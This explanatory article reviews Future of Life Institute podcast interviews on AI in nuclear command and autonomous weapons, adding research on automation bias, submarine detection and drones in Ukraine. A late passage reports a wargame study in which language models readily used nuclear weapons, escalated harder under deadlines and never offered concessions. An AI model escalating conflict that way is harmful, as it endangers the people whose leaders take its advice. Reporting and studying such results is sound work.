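# Gus Docker's Future of Life Institute Podcast interviews on military AI and autonomous weapons

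## Which episodes deal with AI in war, and who made them?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast features long interviews about the risks and uses of powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that also makes grants, runs education projects and presses governments on policy. Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, hosts and directs the podcast. He took over in October 2022, and by the end of 2023 he had published four interviews that deal wholly or partly with AI in war: one with Philip Reiner about the control of nuclear weapons, two with Vincent Boulanin about how AI might affect nuclear risk, and one with Frank Sauer about weapons that choose their own targets.

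Military AI and autonomous weapons are different subjects. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, in the form of ships' guns that fire by themselves on any incoming missile their radar detects. The definition depends on who or what picks the target at the moment of attack, so it excludes a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank by video link, however advanced its electronics. It also excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the strike, although an officer who approves every recommendation in a few seconds may not add much to the decision.

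*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, refers to the systems a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and to carry out or withhold their use. In FLI's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), Reiner says these systems must ensure that the weapons work when the state decides to use them and that nobody can misuse them at any other time. He notes that the term is American and that other nuclear states have different arrangements. Britain keeps its deterrent on submarines, so it needs a very different system from the American one, which has more than 200 component systems. Pakistan has a smaller arsenal and divides authority between soldiers and civilians differently. Because NC3 has so many components, AI can be used in many parts of it, most of them far from any weapon. One example would be a program that sorts radar signals for an early-warning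 centre.

### The four interviews

Docker introduces himself as "the new host" at the start of the Reiner episode, which FLI published on 6 October 2022. Reiner had worked in the Pentagon and the White House before he became chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. The interview is about nuclear command, and AI takes up only about nine of its more than forty minutes, going by FLI's timestamped chapter list. Before turning to AI, Docker and Reiner discuss the age of the technology in nuclear systems, the incentives that drive nuclear states to keep upgrading, and communication between their leaders in a crisis. They spend seven minutes on CATALINK, a secure messaging system for heads of nuclear states that Reiner's institute was developing, and end with Russia's war in Ukraine.

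Docker ended that episode by promising one the following week on how combining AI with nuclear command could go wrong. The episode that fits that description, FLI's *Vincent Boulanin on the Dangers of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2022), came out eight weeks later, on 1 December 2022. Boulanin directs work on the governance of AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and had earlier led a large study of AI and nuclear risk. The recording, which the podcast app Metacast lists at 45 minutes, begins by defining strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or build up its arsenal. It then covers how AI might improve stability, followed by the dangers. The longest chapter, at nine and a half minutes, is about detecting nuclear submarines remotely. Two later chapters distinguish accidental escalation, which is caused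 by a technical failure, a false alarm or an unauthorised act, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other to see the act as escalatory.

The second part, FLI's *Vincent Boulanin on Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed a week later, on 8 December. Its title is broader than the first part's, but four of the eight chapters after the introduction are still about nuclear matters. Docker and Boulanin spend about ten minutes, more than on any other topic, on the proposition that a human should remain in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it. They then spend five minutes on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. The order makes sense because automation bias is the obvious weakness of having a human in the loop, since the person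 may approve everything. The rest covers the use of AI by non-state groups, the information that a launch decision requires, and policy measures to lower the risk.

Docker returned to the subject a year later with FLI's *Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), released on 14 December 2023. It is by far the longest of the four episodes, at an hour and 43 minutes in its podcast listing. Sauer is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, where he works at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight. He has long belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics who want international limits on autonomous weapons, so his position was known before the interview.

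The first half of the Sauer interview is largely military, covering what autonomy in a weapon means, whether it favours attack or defence, drones and cheap ways to stop them, and how autonomy affects the balance of power. The second half moves to reliability, with chapters on tricking autonomous systems and on their unpredictability. The longest chapter, at fourteen minutes, is about whether people will trust these systems too much. The same worry about automation bias came up a year earlier, but here the decisions are smaller and far more frequent. The last quarter of an hour covers law and politics.

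FLI has published a full transcript of only one of the four episodes, the Reiner interview, so Docker's questions and Reiner's answers can be quoted. Its pages for both Boulanin episodes still have "Coming soon" in place of a transcript, and its page for the Sauer episode has no transcript. For these three episodes, the chapter lists show which questions came up and for how long. The arguments given below for Boulanin and Sauer come from their own publications, and they may have put things differently to Docker.

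### Other episodes on war

Several of Docker's other interviews touch on AI in war but don't focus on it. Carl Robichaud discussed the new nuclear arms race and how the world might reach a period of lower risk, and Christian Ruhl talked about hotlines between the United States and China. In FLI's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War* (2024), the journalist went through a nuclear attack second by second. The episode has chapters on detection and on decisions under time pressure, two tasks for which a military might want AI.

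A more recent episode, *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?*, seems to deal more directly with AI in war. It came out on 25 September 2026 and features Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who covers the American military's use of AI. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The list of related interviews beside FLI's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)* gives the episode's title and date but doesn't name the interviewer. Judging by its title, the episode is about software that speeds up targeting while a person still gives the order, a case that the definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out. Among the episodes that FLI lists from then until 2 December 2026, the date of *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, no other title concerns war.

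The podcast covered autonomous weapons for years before Docker arrived, in interviews by the previous hosts, Ariel Conn and Lucas Perry. FLI's *Heather Roff and Peter Asaro on Autonomous Weapons* discusses the problem of definition. FLI's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects of Autonomous Weapons* covers escalation, unpredictability, and swarms as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons, discussed lethal autonomous weapons and, with Michael Horowitz, AI and nuclear weapons. FLI keeps all of these in the same catalogue as Docker's episodes, so a listener searching for the subject will find interviews by all three hosts.

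### The publisher's stake

FLI has taken a side in the debate that these interviews cover. In July 2015 it published an open letter, later signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would not require rare materials or large facilities. If one major military power pushed ahead with them, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap and plentiful and eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories did not object to all military AI, but they thought an arms race in autonomous weapons would be bad for everyone, including the states that started it.

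Two years later FLI turned the argument into a film. *Slaughterbots* (2017), made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers use them on politicians and then on students. Campaigners screened the film in Geneva during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It reached a very large audience and drew objections from people who knew the field. Scharre argued in a rebuttal that it ignored the defences that would be developed against such drones, and that governments had little reason to mass-produce them for killing civilians. FLI still had him on the podcast later, which counts in its favour as a publisher.

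In the short film *Artificial Escalation* (2023), the United States and China have both built AI into their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and a crisis around Taiwan turns into a war faster than the officers in charge can follow. The film came out about seven months after the Boulanin interviews and dramatises much the same fear. Both films are fiction made to persuade, not evidence that the events in them are likely.

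FLI's demands have become more exact since 2015. The letter covered "offensive" weapons, a term that is hard to apply to a drone that can both defend a base and attack one. FLI has since supported a two-part treaty, close to what the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. They would regulate the rest so that a human keeps meaningful control over where, when and against what the weapon acts. FLI now has a head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, who argued for international agreements, including a possible UN treaty, in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, another outlet's podcast episode about the dispute between the AI company and the US Defense Department.

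This history probably matters more for the choice of guests than for anything Docker says. None of the guests in the four interviews builds, buys or commands autonomous weapons. Reiner and Boulanin work on reducing nuclear risk, and Sauer has argued for legal limits. An official from a defence ministry that thinks autonomy will save its soldiers' lives, or someone from a company that sells it, would have argued the other side with more conviction than an interviewer can. The guests do not simply repeat FLI's position, though. Reiner told Docker that machine learning could improve a fair number of NC3 components, and that very reliable command systems can make nuclear states safer and even allow them to keep fewer warheads.

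### Docker as interviewer

Docker's own opinions are hard to find in the Reiner transcript. He asks short questions, often for a definition or an example. His first is "What are NC3s?" When Reiner warns that a state can adopt technology so fast that it makes itself less safe, Docker asks for an example, and Reiner cites the nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia says it is developing. When Reiner mentions that officials talk to one another over WhatsApp, Docker asks whether this is true of nuclear states. This approach suits a listener new to the subject and gives the guest a lot of freedom in how he answers.

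Docker sometimes states his own views. He calls communication between states "an almost pure good", then immediately asks what the downsides might be. He describes how each state's upgrades push its rivals to upgrade in turn, which Reiner then identifies as the security dilemma. He goes a little further on AI, saying that automated systems in NC3 would need an error rate far below that of self-driving cars, and that experience with the cars shows how hard that is to reach. Reiner agrees. Docker doesn't mention FLI's campaign or argue for a ban during the conversation. His guest appearance on Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* is a better guide to his general outlook. Its summary presents him as active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and as excited about the future despite the risks from AI.

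Docker's most probing questions are about CATALINK. After Reiner explains that anyone can inspect the code, Docker asks whether a state might still fear that somebody had tampered with the hardware. Reiner replies that each state would choose its own. When Docker then asks what stands in the way of the system, Reiner says the obstacle is more political than technical.

At other points Docker does not challenge what Reiner says. Reiner says that Russia and China have been less clear than the United States about keeping launch decisions away from machines, and that some of their activities suggest the opposite. Docker does not ask which activities, and moves on to why AI in NC3 could be dangerous. Reiner also says that the United States had announced it would not develop anti-satellite technologies. In fact, Vice President Kamala Harris had announced in April 2022 only that the country would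 end destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. Docker asks what such capabilities are but does not question the claim. The transcript prints Reiner's answer under Docker's name, so a reader could attribute the mistake to Docker.

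## How could AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war depends largely on what it is used for. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Reiner complains that public discussion of AI in nuclear command systems, or NC3, is too broad. He thinks that in the 1970s some of the 200-odd American subsystems were already using what engineers then called artificial intelligence to process signals and combine data, though few people would call those tools AI now. If a program that removes noise from a radio signal fails, an operator may only have to ask for the message again, whereas people who worry about AI in NC3 are usually thinking of the final launch decision.

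The most extreme proposal is a "dead hand", a system that would launch a retaliatory strike by itself if an attack had killed a country's leaders and no orders could get through. Reiner told Docker about an article from 2018 or 2019 that urged the United States to build one. Curtis McGiffin, whose surname the transcript gives as "McGibbon", wrote it with a co-author. With a dead hand, an enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the president first, but the system would have to recognise an attack correctly with nobody left to check. Reiner suspected that the article reflected debates in classified circles, but he had seen no sign that the United States was moving towards automated launch.

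The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that accounts of the system conflict. In most accounts, Perimeter would contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order, but people would still have to launch the missiles.

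### Reiner's three levels of risk

Reiner sorts the dangers of AI in NC3 into tactical, operational and strategic ones. At the tactical level, a model gives a wrong output, perhaps because someone has tampered with it. Such a fault could be hard to find because, according to Reiner, the head of US Strategic Command has said publicly that even he doesn't fully understand how NC3 works. Errors can also compound as one component passes its results to the next.

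The operational danger comes from tight coupling, in which signal, decision and action follow one another so closely that no one has time to stop the sequence. Reiner expects accidents in any tightly coupled system, and he thinks machine learning makes them more likely because models can fail in unfamiliar conditions and their users often can't see why. At the strategic level, deterrence requires each rival state to trust that the other's systems will behave as claimed, which is harder when neither can inspect the other's software.

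One fault could pass through all three levels. For example, a model might misclassify a weather balloon as a missile. Procedures tied to the warning could then put bombers on alert within minutes, before anyone has checked the track. The rival state would see the bombers moving and have to guess why.

### Strategic stability and the security dilemma

Reiner thinks states will adopt AI in NC3 partly because they can't tell how much progress their rivals have made. If American officials see China moving toward adoption, he says, it would almost be irresponsible for them not to explore the same technology. China can reason the same way about the United States. This is the security dilemma again, and it can leave both states less safe.

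*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) is the final report of a two-year SIPRI project. It divides strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first, and arms race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons. Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. In a crisis, a state can wait if it is sure it could retaliate, but it may feel pressure to use its weapons early if it fears losing them.

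AI could therefore help by making states more confident that they can retaliate. Boulanin and colleagues list several ways this might happen. Faster and more reliable warning would give leaders a better picture of events. Software can predict when equipment will fail and help protect command systems against cyberattack, while uncrewed submarines could make a nuclear force harder to destroy. AI could also improve war games and help inspectors verify arms control treaties. For example, the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests was already working on machine learning for its detection network. However, a state accused of cheating has little reason to accept a finding based on a model that nobody can fully explain.

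Reiner makes a similar argument for reliable NC3. He admits that it is counterintuitive, since the same systems make nuclear weapons easier to use effectively. But he says it is destabilising if the leaders of India or Pakistan doubt that their systems will work when needed. He also argues that a state needs fewer spare weapons if it trusts its weapons to work after an attack, and cites the large reductions at the end of the Cold War.

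The logic is sound for retaliation, but the historical example is weak. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, and better relations could explain the cuts even if better command systems played no part. A reliable command system would also help a state carry out a first strike, and its rival can't know which use the state intends. Boulanin and colleagues add that the effect depends on who makes the improvement. If a weaker power uses AI to protect its forces, the balance may become more stable, but the same improvement by a dominant power could leave the weaker side feeling exposed.

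### Could AI find nuclear submarines?

Docker and Boulanin spent much of their first interview on missile submarines, which matter because they are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. If AI revealed where they are, it would threaten the second-strike capability that several countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

The worry is that submarines could be detected by the many traces they leave besides noise. ANU Reporter's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s* describes how a submarine disturbs the surrounding water and the Earth's magnetic field, and how nuclear submarines also emit radiation. Each signal is faint, but software might pick it out of a large amount of sensor data. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, argues that AI is already making the ocean transparent. He thinks this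 could either increase or reduce stability.

Researchers studying missile submarines have recently been more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for sound without emitting any, could improve detection. He expects gradual gains and considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. An attacker hoping to escape retaliation would also have to find and destroy the whole fleet before any of it could fire. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, as Stefanick (2025) points out, and searching for them would be enormously expensive, with a very uncertain result.

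The smaller British and Chinese submarine fleets have less room to hide because they must pass through known chokepoints, where an enemy could place sensors in advance. Horowitz thinks even this would take so many sensors that batteries, electronics and AI would all have to improve a great deal first. Present evidence favours the sceptics on what is technically possible, but the danger remains because governments act on what they believe. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a state may feel insecure merely because a rival is investing in AI, long before the technology works.

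### Two paths to escalation

Going by the Future of Life Institute chapter list, Docker and Boulanin spent about six minutes on each of two topics, accidental escalation and inadvertent escalation. The two scenarios here build on dangers that Horowitz describes and are not from that conversation.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state deliberately does something it doesn't expect to be escalatory, and it can happen even if every system works as designed. In a crisis, for example, one state might send underwater drones to follow its rival's missile submarines. It only wants to know where they are and regards this as ordinary surveillance, but the rival thinks it is preparing a strike that would disarm it. The rival could then put its land-based missiles on high alert, or even fire them while it still can.

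Accidental escalation could start with an AI warning system that a military has trained to recognise missile launches. The system has to learn from simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones, so it could misread something that the simulations left out. A similar error happened in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction to his superiors. The episode shows that avoiding escalation could depend on one person doubting the system.

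Docker's comparison with self-driving cars concerns how reliable such a system would have to be, which is easier to understand with numbers. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

Suppose the sensors record 10,000 events a year that might be missiles, such as rocket launches, fires and reflections of sunlight, and the software mistakes one in a million of them for an attack. That gives 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 false alarms a year, or one per century on average. Over 50 years the expected number is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

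Now suppose that a real attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and that the system always detects it. There would then be an average of 0.001 real alarms a year and 0.01 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is false is 0.01 ÷ 0.011, or about 91%. Even with software that is right 999,999 times in a million, an officer who hears the alarm should assume it is probably false. Engineers would have to cut the error rate by another factor of ten to make real alarms as common as false ones.

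The answer changes in a crisis. If the chance of a real attack that year rises to one in ten, only about 9% of alarms would be false. The officer would be right to take an alarm more seriously, but a 9% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake is still terrible. Militaries can reduce the risk by waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the first. This helps only if the two sensors don't fail for the same reason, and using a single AI model to interpret both sets of data could introduce a shared weakness.

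### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, and nuclear states have made pledges along these lines. But besides being in the loop, Petrov had a reason to doubt the alarm, and he acted on it.

The first difficulty is how little time leaders have to respond to a warning. Reiner recalls a former American national security adviser who said he would have three minutes to work out what a warning meant, and the president would then have four minutes to decide. Reiner thinks the pressure has grown since then. AI could ease it by recognising a launch sooner, which would leave more time to think. But a government could also use the extra minutes to demand a faster response.

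The president also sees sensor data only after officers and machines have selected and summarised it, and more AI would mean more of that work happening out of sight. Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, which seemed too few for a real attack. If the screen had shown him only a verdict and a 99% confidence score, he would have had less evidence to judge by.

Automation bias makes both problems worse. Horowitz's examples include American Patriot missile crews in 2003, who fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's identification. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the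 plane as civilian and that the crew overrode it.

Kahn and colleagues tested how often future officers make these mistakes. In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

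Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

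The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the AI had been thoroughly tested, but this made almost no difference to the public. This is encouraging because it suggests that the cadets' trust depended on evidence of reliability.

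The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds counted. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which someone's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, which makes about 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

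The task was very different from work in a nuclear warning centre, and the cadets faced no real consequences. The experiment also could not show whether their training caused the difference, since they had chosen a military career and took the survey three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An 8% error rate would also be alarming if the decision were whether to report a nuclear attack. Making the AI more accurate may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be less prepared for a warning system's error if the system has been right for 20 years.

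### What has changed since the interviews

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A state that fears a disarming attack has more reason to automate its warning or response than one secure enough to keep slow, familiar procedures, so North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States.

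Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. Users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and he thinks AI poses the greatest risk to stability during this period. After some failures, they may trust it too little and miss real benefits, such as better detection of false warnings. With experience, their trust should come closer to what the technology deserves. He admits that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this. Russia is an awkward case, since it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but has still pursued an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. He attributes this to Russia's sense of inferiority in conventional forces. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

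A newer concern is that leaders might ask language models for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side that suffered it knew about it.

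At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six out of eight. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have underestimated how readily it escalates.

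All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the accident rule turned it into full-scale war. These were accidental escalations in the sense used here, though GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that a single accident could cause all-out war.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of how likely a real war would be. Payne invented the states and gave the game a winner, and in some scenarios he told the players that their opportunity might not come again. Such instructions reward aggression. No humans played the same game, so the results can't show how much more readily the models used nuclear weapons than people would have under those rules. The deadlines also came with different storylines, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. Developers have since released newer models.

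Payne's models had eight ways to make concessions, starting with a minimal one, and never used any of them, even when they were losing. This may be the most worrying result for anyone considering such models as advisers. The Cuban missile crisis ended in 1962 after the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly promised to withdraw its own from Turkey. A president who relied on similar models for advice might never hear such a deal suggested.

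## What do autonomous weapons change on the battlefield?

Docker and Sauer spent the first twelve minutes of their 2023 interview discussing what autonomy means in a weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute chapter list. Sauer's arguments here come mainly from his paper *Stepping back from the brink* (2021).

### Autonomy as a function

Sauer treats autonomy as a property of the separate tasks in an attack rather than as a type of machine. An attack involves finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack, firing at it and assessing the damage, and software can take over any of these steps. A drone that flies between programmed points does part of the searching without a pilot, which worries few people. Sauer is concerned with selecting targets and firing at them, because people who automate those steps hand over the decision to use force.

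On this view, a weapon can be autonomous without AI. Ships' missile-defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, already qualify, as does Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar, which it then attacks. Some governments wanted to call missile defences "automatic" to keep them out of the debate. Sauer replies that engineers have no agreed line between automatic and autonomous, and that what a weapon attacks matters more.

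A ship's crew can switch a defensive gun to automatic for a short time, on the open sea, against objects that move like missiles. A drone that hunts people in a town would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and recognize whether the soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. Sauer sees no humanitarian problem with the gun, which protects the ship's crew. He thinks the drone would violate human dignity even if it never hit a civilian, because a machine that can't understand what killing means would treat a person as a data point.

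Critics object that dignity has no agreed definition. Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell doesn't understand killing, so the difference must lie in the gunner's decision to fire. If so, the dignity argument against autonomous weapons is stronger when a drone can roam for hours than when a person has picked one building as the target.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Nearly all the drones in Ukraine still have a pilot. In Bateman and Feldstein's *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Steve Feldstein, who studies technology and war, says that about 10,000 of some 2.4 million drones used AI in 2024, or roughly 0.4%. He thinks the share has grown a little since. He estimates that Ukraine made around 4.5 million drones for the front in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before.

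The usual form of AI is a lock-on system. The pilot flies to within a few hundred metres of a target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it. Feldstein puts the cost at $100 to $400 per drone. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person selects the target.

A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently went further. A small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its final target itself. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's software could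 reportedly recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and never reached them.

The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and the investigators found cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it doesn't prove that they chose their targets. A cruise missile also flies without a pilot, to coordinates that someone has stored in it. The claim that the drone chose its target depends on its unencrypted computer, where the experts say they found code showing what kinds of object it would attack. The Times photographed the same type of computer in two other drones, but its article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

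Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Ukrainian brigades have used it, and it can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. However, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

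### The military case for autonomy

Sauer wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, but he also explains the case for autonomy. A remotely controlled weapon depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam or hijack, and it always reacts late because a person has to see the picture and respond. With autonomy, one person could supervise hundreds of weapons, and fewer soldiers would have to go near the enemy. Supporters add that machines don't panic or take revenge, and that because machines have no life to protect, they could hold their fire for longer and might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

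The war has most strongly supported the argument about radio links. In Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, explains that pilots often lose the signal even without jamming. Many strikes are 30 to 40 kilometres away, and a drone that descends to hit a vehicle drops behind a hill, a wood or the curve of the Earth.

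Azhnyuk sells software that solves this problem, but geometry supports his claim. Over flat ground, with the pilot's antenna near ground level, radio reaches about 4.1 × √h kilometres, where h is the drone's height in metres. The range falls from about 37 kilometres when the drone is at 80 metres to about 9 when it is at 5 metres, so a pilot more than 9 kilometres away would lose control just before impact.

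Missile defence shows the value of speed, but it is less certain that autonomous weapons reduce the need for soldiers. Feldstein says that Ukraine uses drones to make up for a shortage of infantry, yet most of the drones still need a pilot each. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre tells Luisa Rodriguez that the inventor of the Gatling gun expected faster fire to reduce the number of soldiers and save lives, but it made war deadlier. The claim that autonomous weapons are more precise has the least evidence. The Zaporizhzhia drone missed its target and killed three civilians, though one failure can't show how such drones perform on average.

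### Do cheap drones favour attack or defence?

Sauer's paper emphasises that swarms of cheap drones could overwhelm a defender's air defences, and that an army can't afford to shoot each one down with an expensive missile. At the front in Ukraine, though, drones have mostly helped the defender. Both sides can watch almost the whole battlefield and hit whatever moves, so neither can gather enough troops for a breakthrough. Feldstein notes that Russia spent 14 months encircling a single city in Donetsk.

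Behind the front, the attacker has had the advantage. Feldstein compares long-range drones costing $20,000 to $30,000 with defensive missiles costing $500,000 to $1 million, so each missile costs about 17 to 50 times as much as a drone.

Ukraine has therefore turned to cheaper interceptor drones. Azhnyuk says his company's model can reach 326 kilometres an hour, while the Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia uses against cities, cruises at about 220. Russia then introduced faster, jet-powered drones, which made up 70% of the 96 strike drones it launched on 28 August 2026, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). A month later, Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was destroying more than half of the jet drones and that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on more. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side.

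So cheap drones seem to help defenders hold ground, but they also make it easier to bombard territory behind the front. Most of this evidence concerns piloted or pre-programmed drones, so we can't tell from it what autonomy would do. Scharre thinks the larger change would come from drones that coordinate with one another. Ten thousand drones attacking together from several directions could do much more than the same number each looking for its own target, and might break the stalemate at the front. He expects this to take decades.

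### Nets, jamming and cables

Docker and Sauer spent eleven minutes on low-tech defences, which Sauer's 2021 paper hardly covers. Jamming is the most important of these in Ukraine, and both armies have found ways around it. One is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind it and can't be jammed. Azhnyuk says that 20 kilometres of cable adds about three kilograms, so the drone has to be bigger and can carry only one or two kilograms of explosive. The practical limit on cable length is about 30 kilometres. At the $32 per kilometre given in the podcast's chapter list, 20 kilometres would cost $640, more than Feldstein's price for a lock-on system.

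Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to adopt autonomous drones, because a drone that doesn't need a link to its pilot becomes more useful to an attacker as defenders cut that link more reliably.

Nets don't have this weakness, since they stop a drone whether a pilot or a computer is steering it. A photograph in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) shows a piloted Russian drone caught in a net above a road in Druzhkivka, eastern Ukraine. This is evidence that nets can work, but not of how often they do. A barrier also has to stop the drone far enough from people. The building in Zaporizhzhia kept the drone away from the propane tanks, but the explosion still killed three people.

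### Deception and unfamiliar surroundings

Removing the pilot gives an enemy new ways to interfere. False satellite signals can mislead a drone about its position, and Sauer thinks Iran may have captured an American drone this way in 2011. Image recognition can also be fooled. A neural network learns patterns in pixels, so a change that a person would ignore can make it misclassify an image. A few strips of reflective tape can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and researchers have made a model turtle that software mistook for a rifle. Sauer expects facial recognition to be easy to defeat, which makes the face-recognising drones in *Slaughterbots* less plausible.

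The evidence from Zaporizhzhia only partly supports Sauer. The drone carried stored images of the terrain that could keep it on course, so false satellite signals might not have diverted it. But a drone that looks for propane tanks might also attack a cheap dummy of one. Sauer argued in 2021 that developers had too little data from real battlefields. That is probably less true now that millions of drones with cameras have flown over Ukraine, but their footage may not help much in a jungle or a different city.

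Ordinary software errors add to the problem. Sauer cites an estimate that good software still has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, so a weapon with ten million lines would contain 1,000 to 5,000 errors. Programmers can find and correct a faulty line, but they can't remove a single mistake from a neural network in the same way. Every drone with the same software would also share its mistakes, so a thousand drones could all misidentify the same type of vehicle, where a tired soldier might misidentify one vehicle. Automation bias could stop the drones' operators from noticing.

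The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The risk grows with the size of the area the weapon searches and the time it spends searching.

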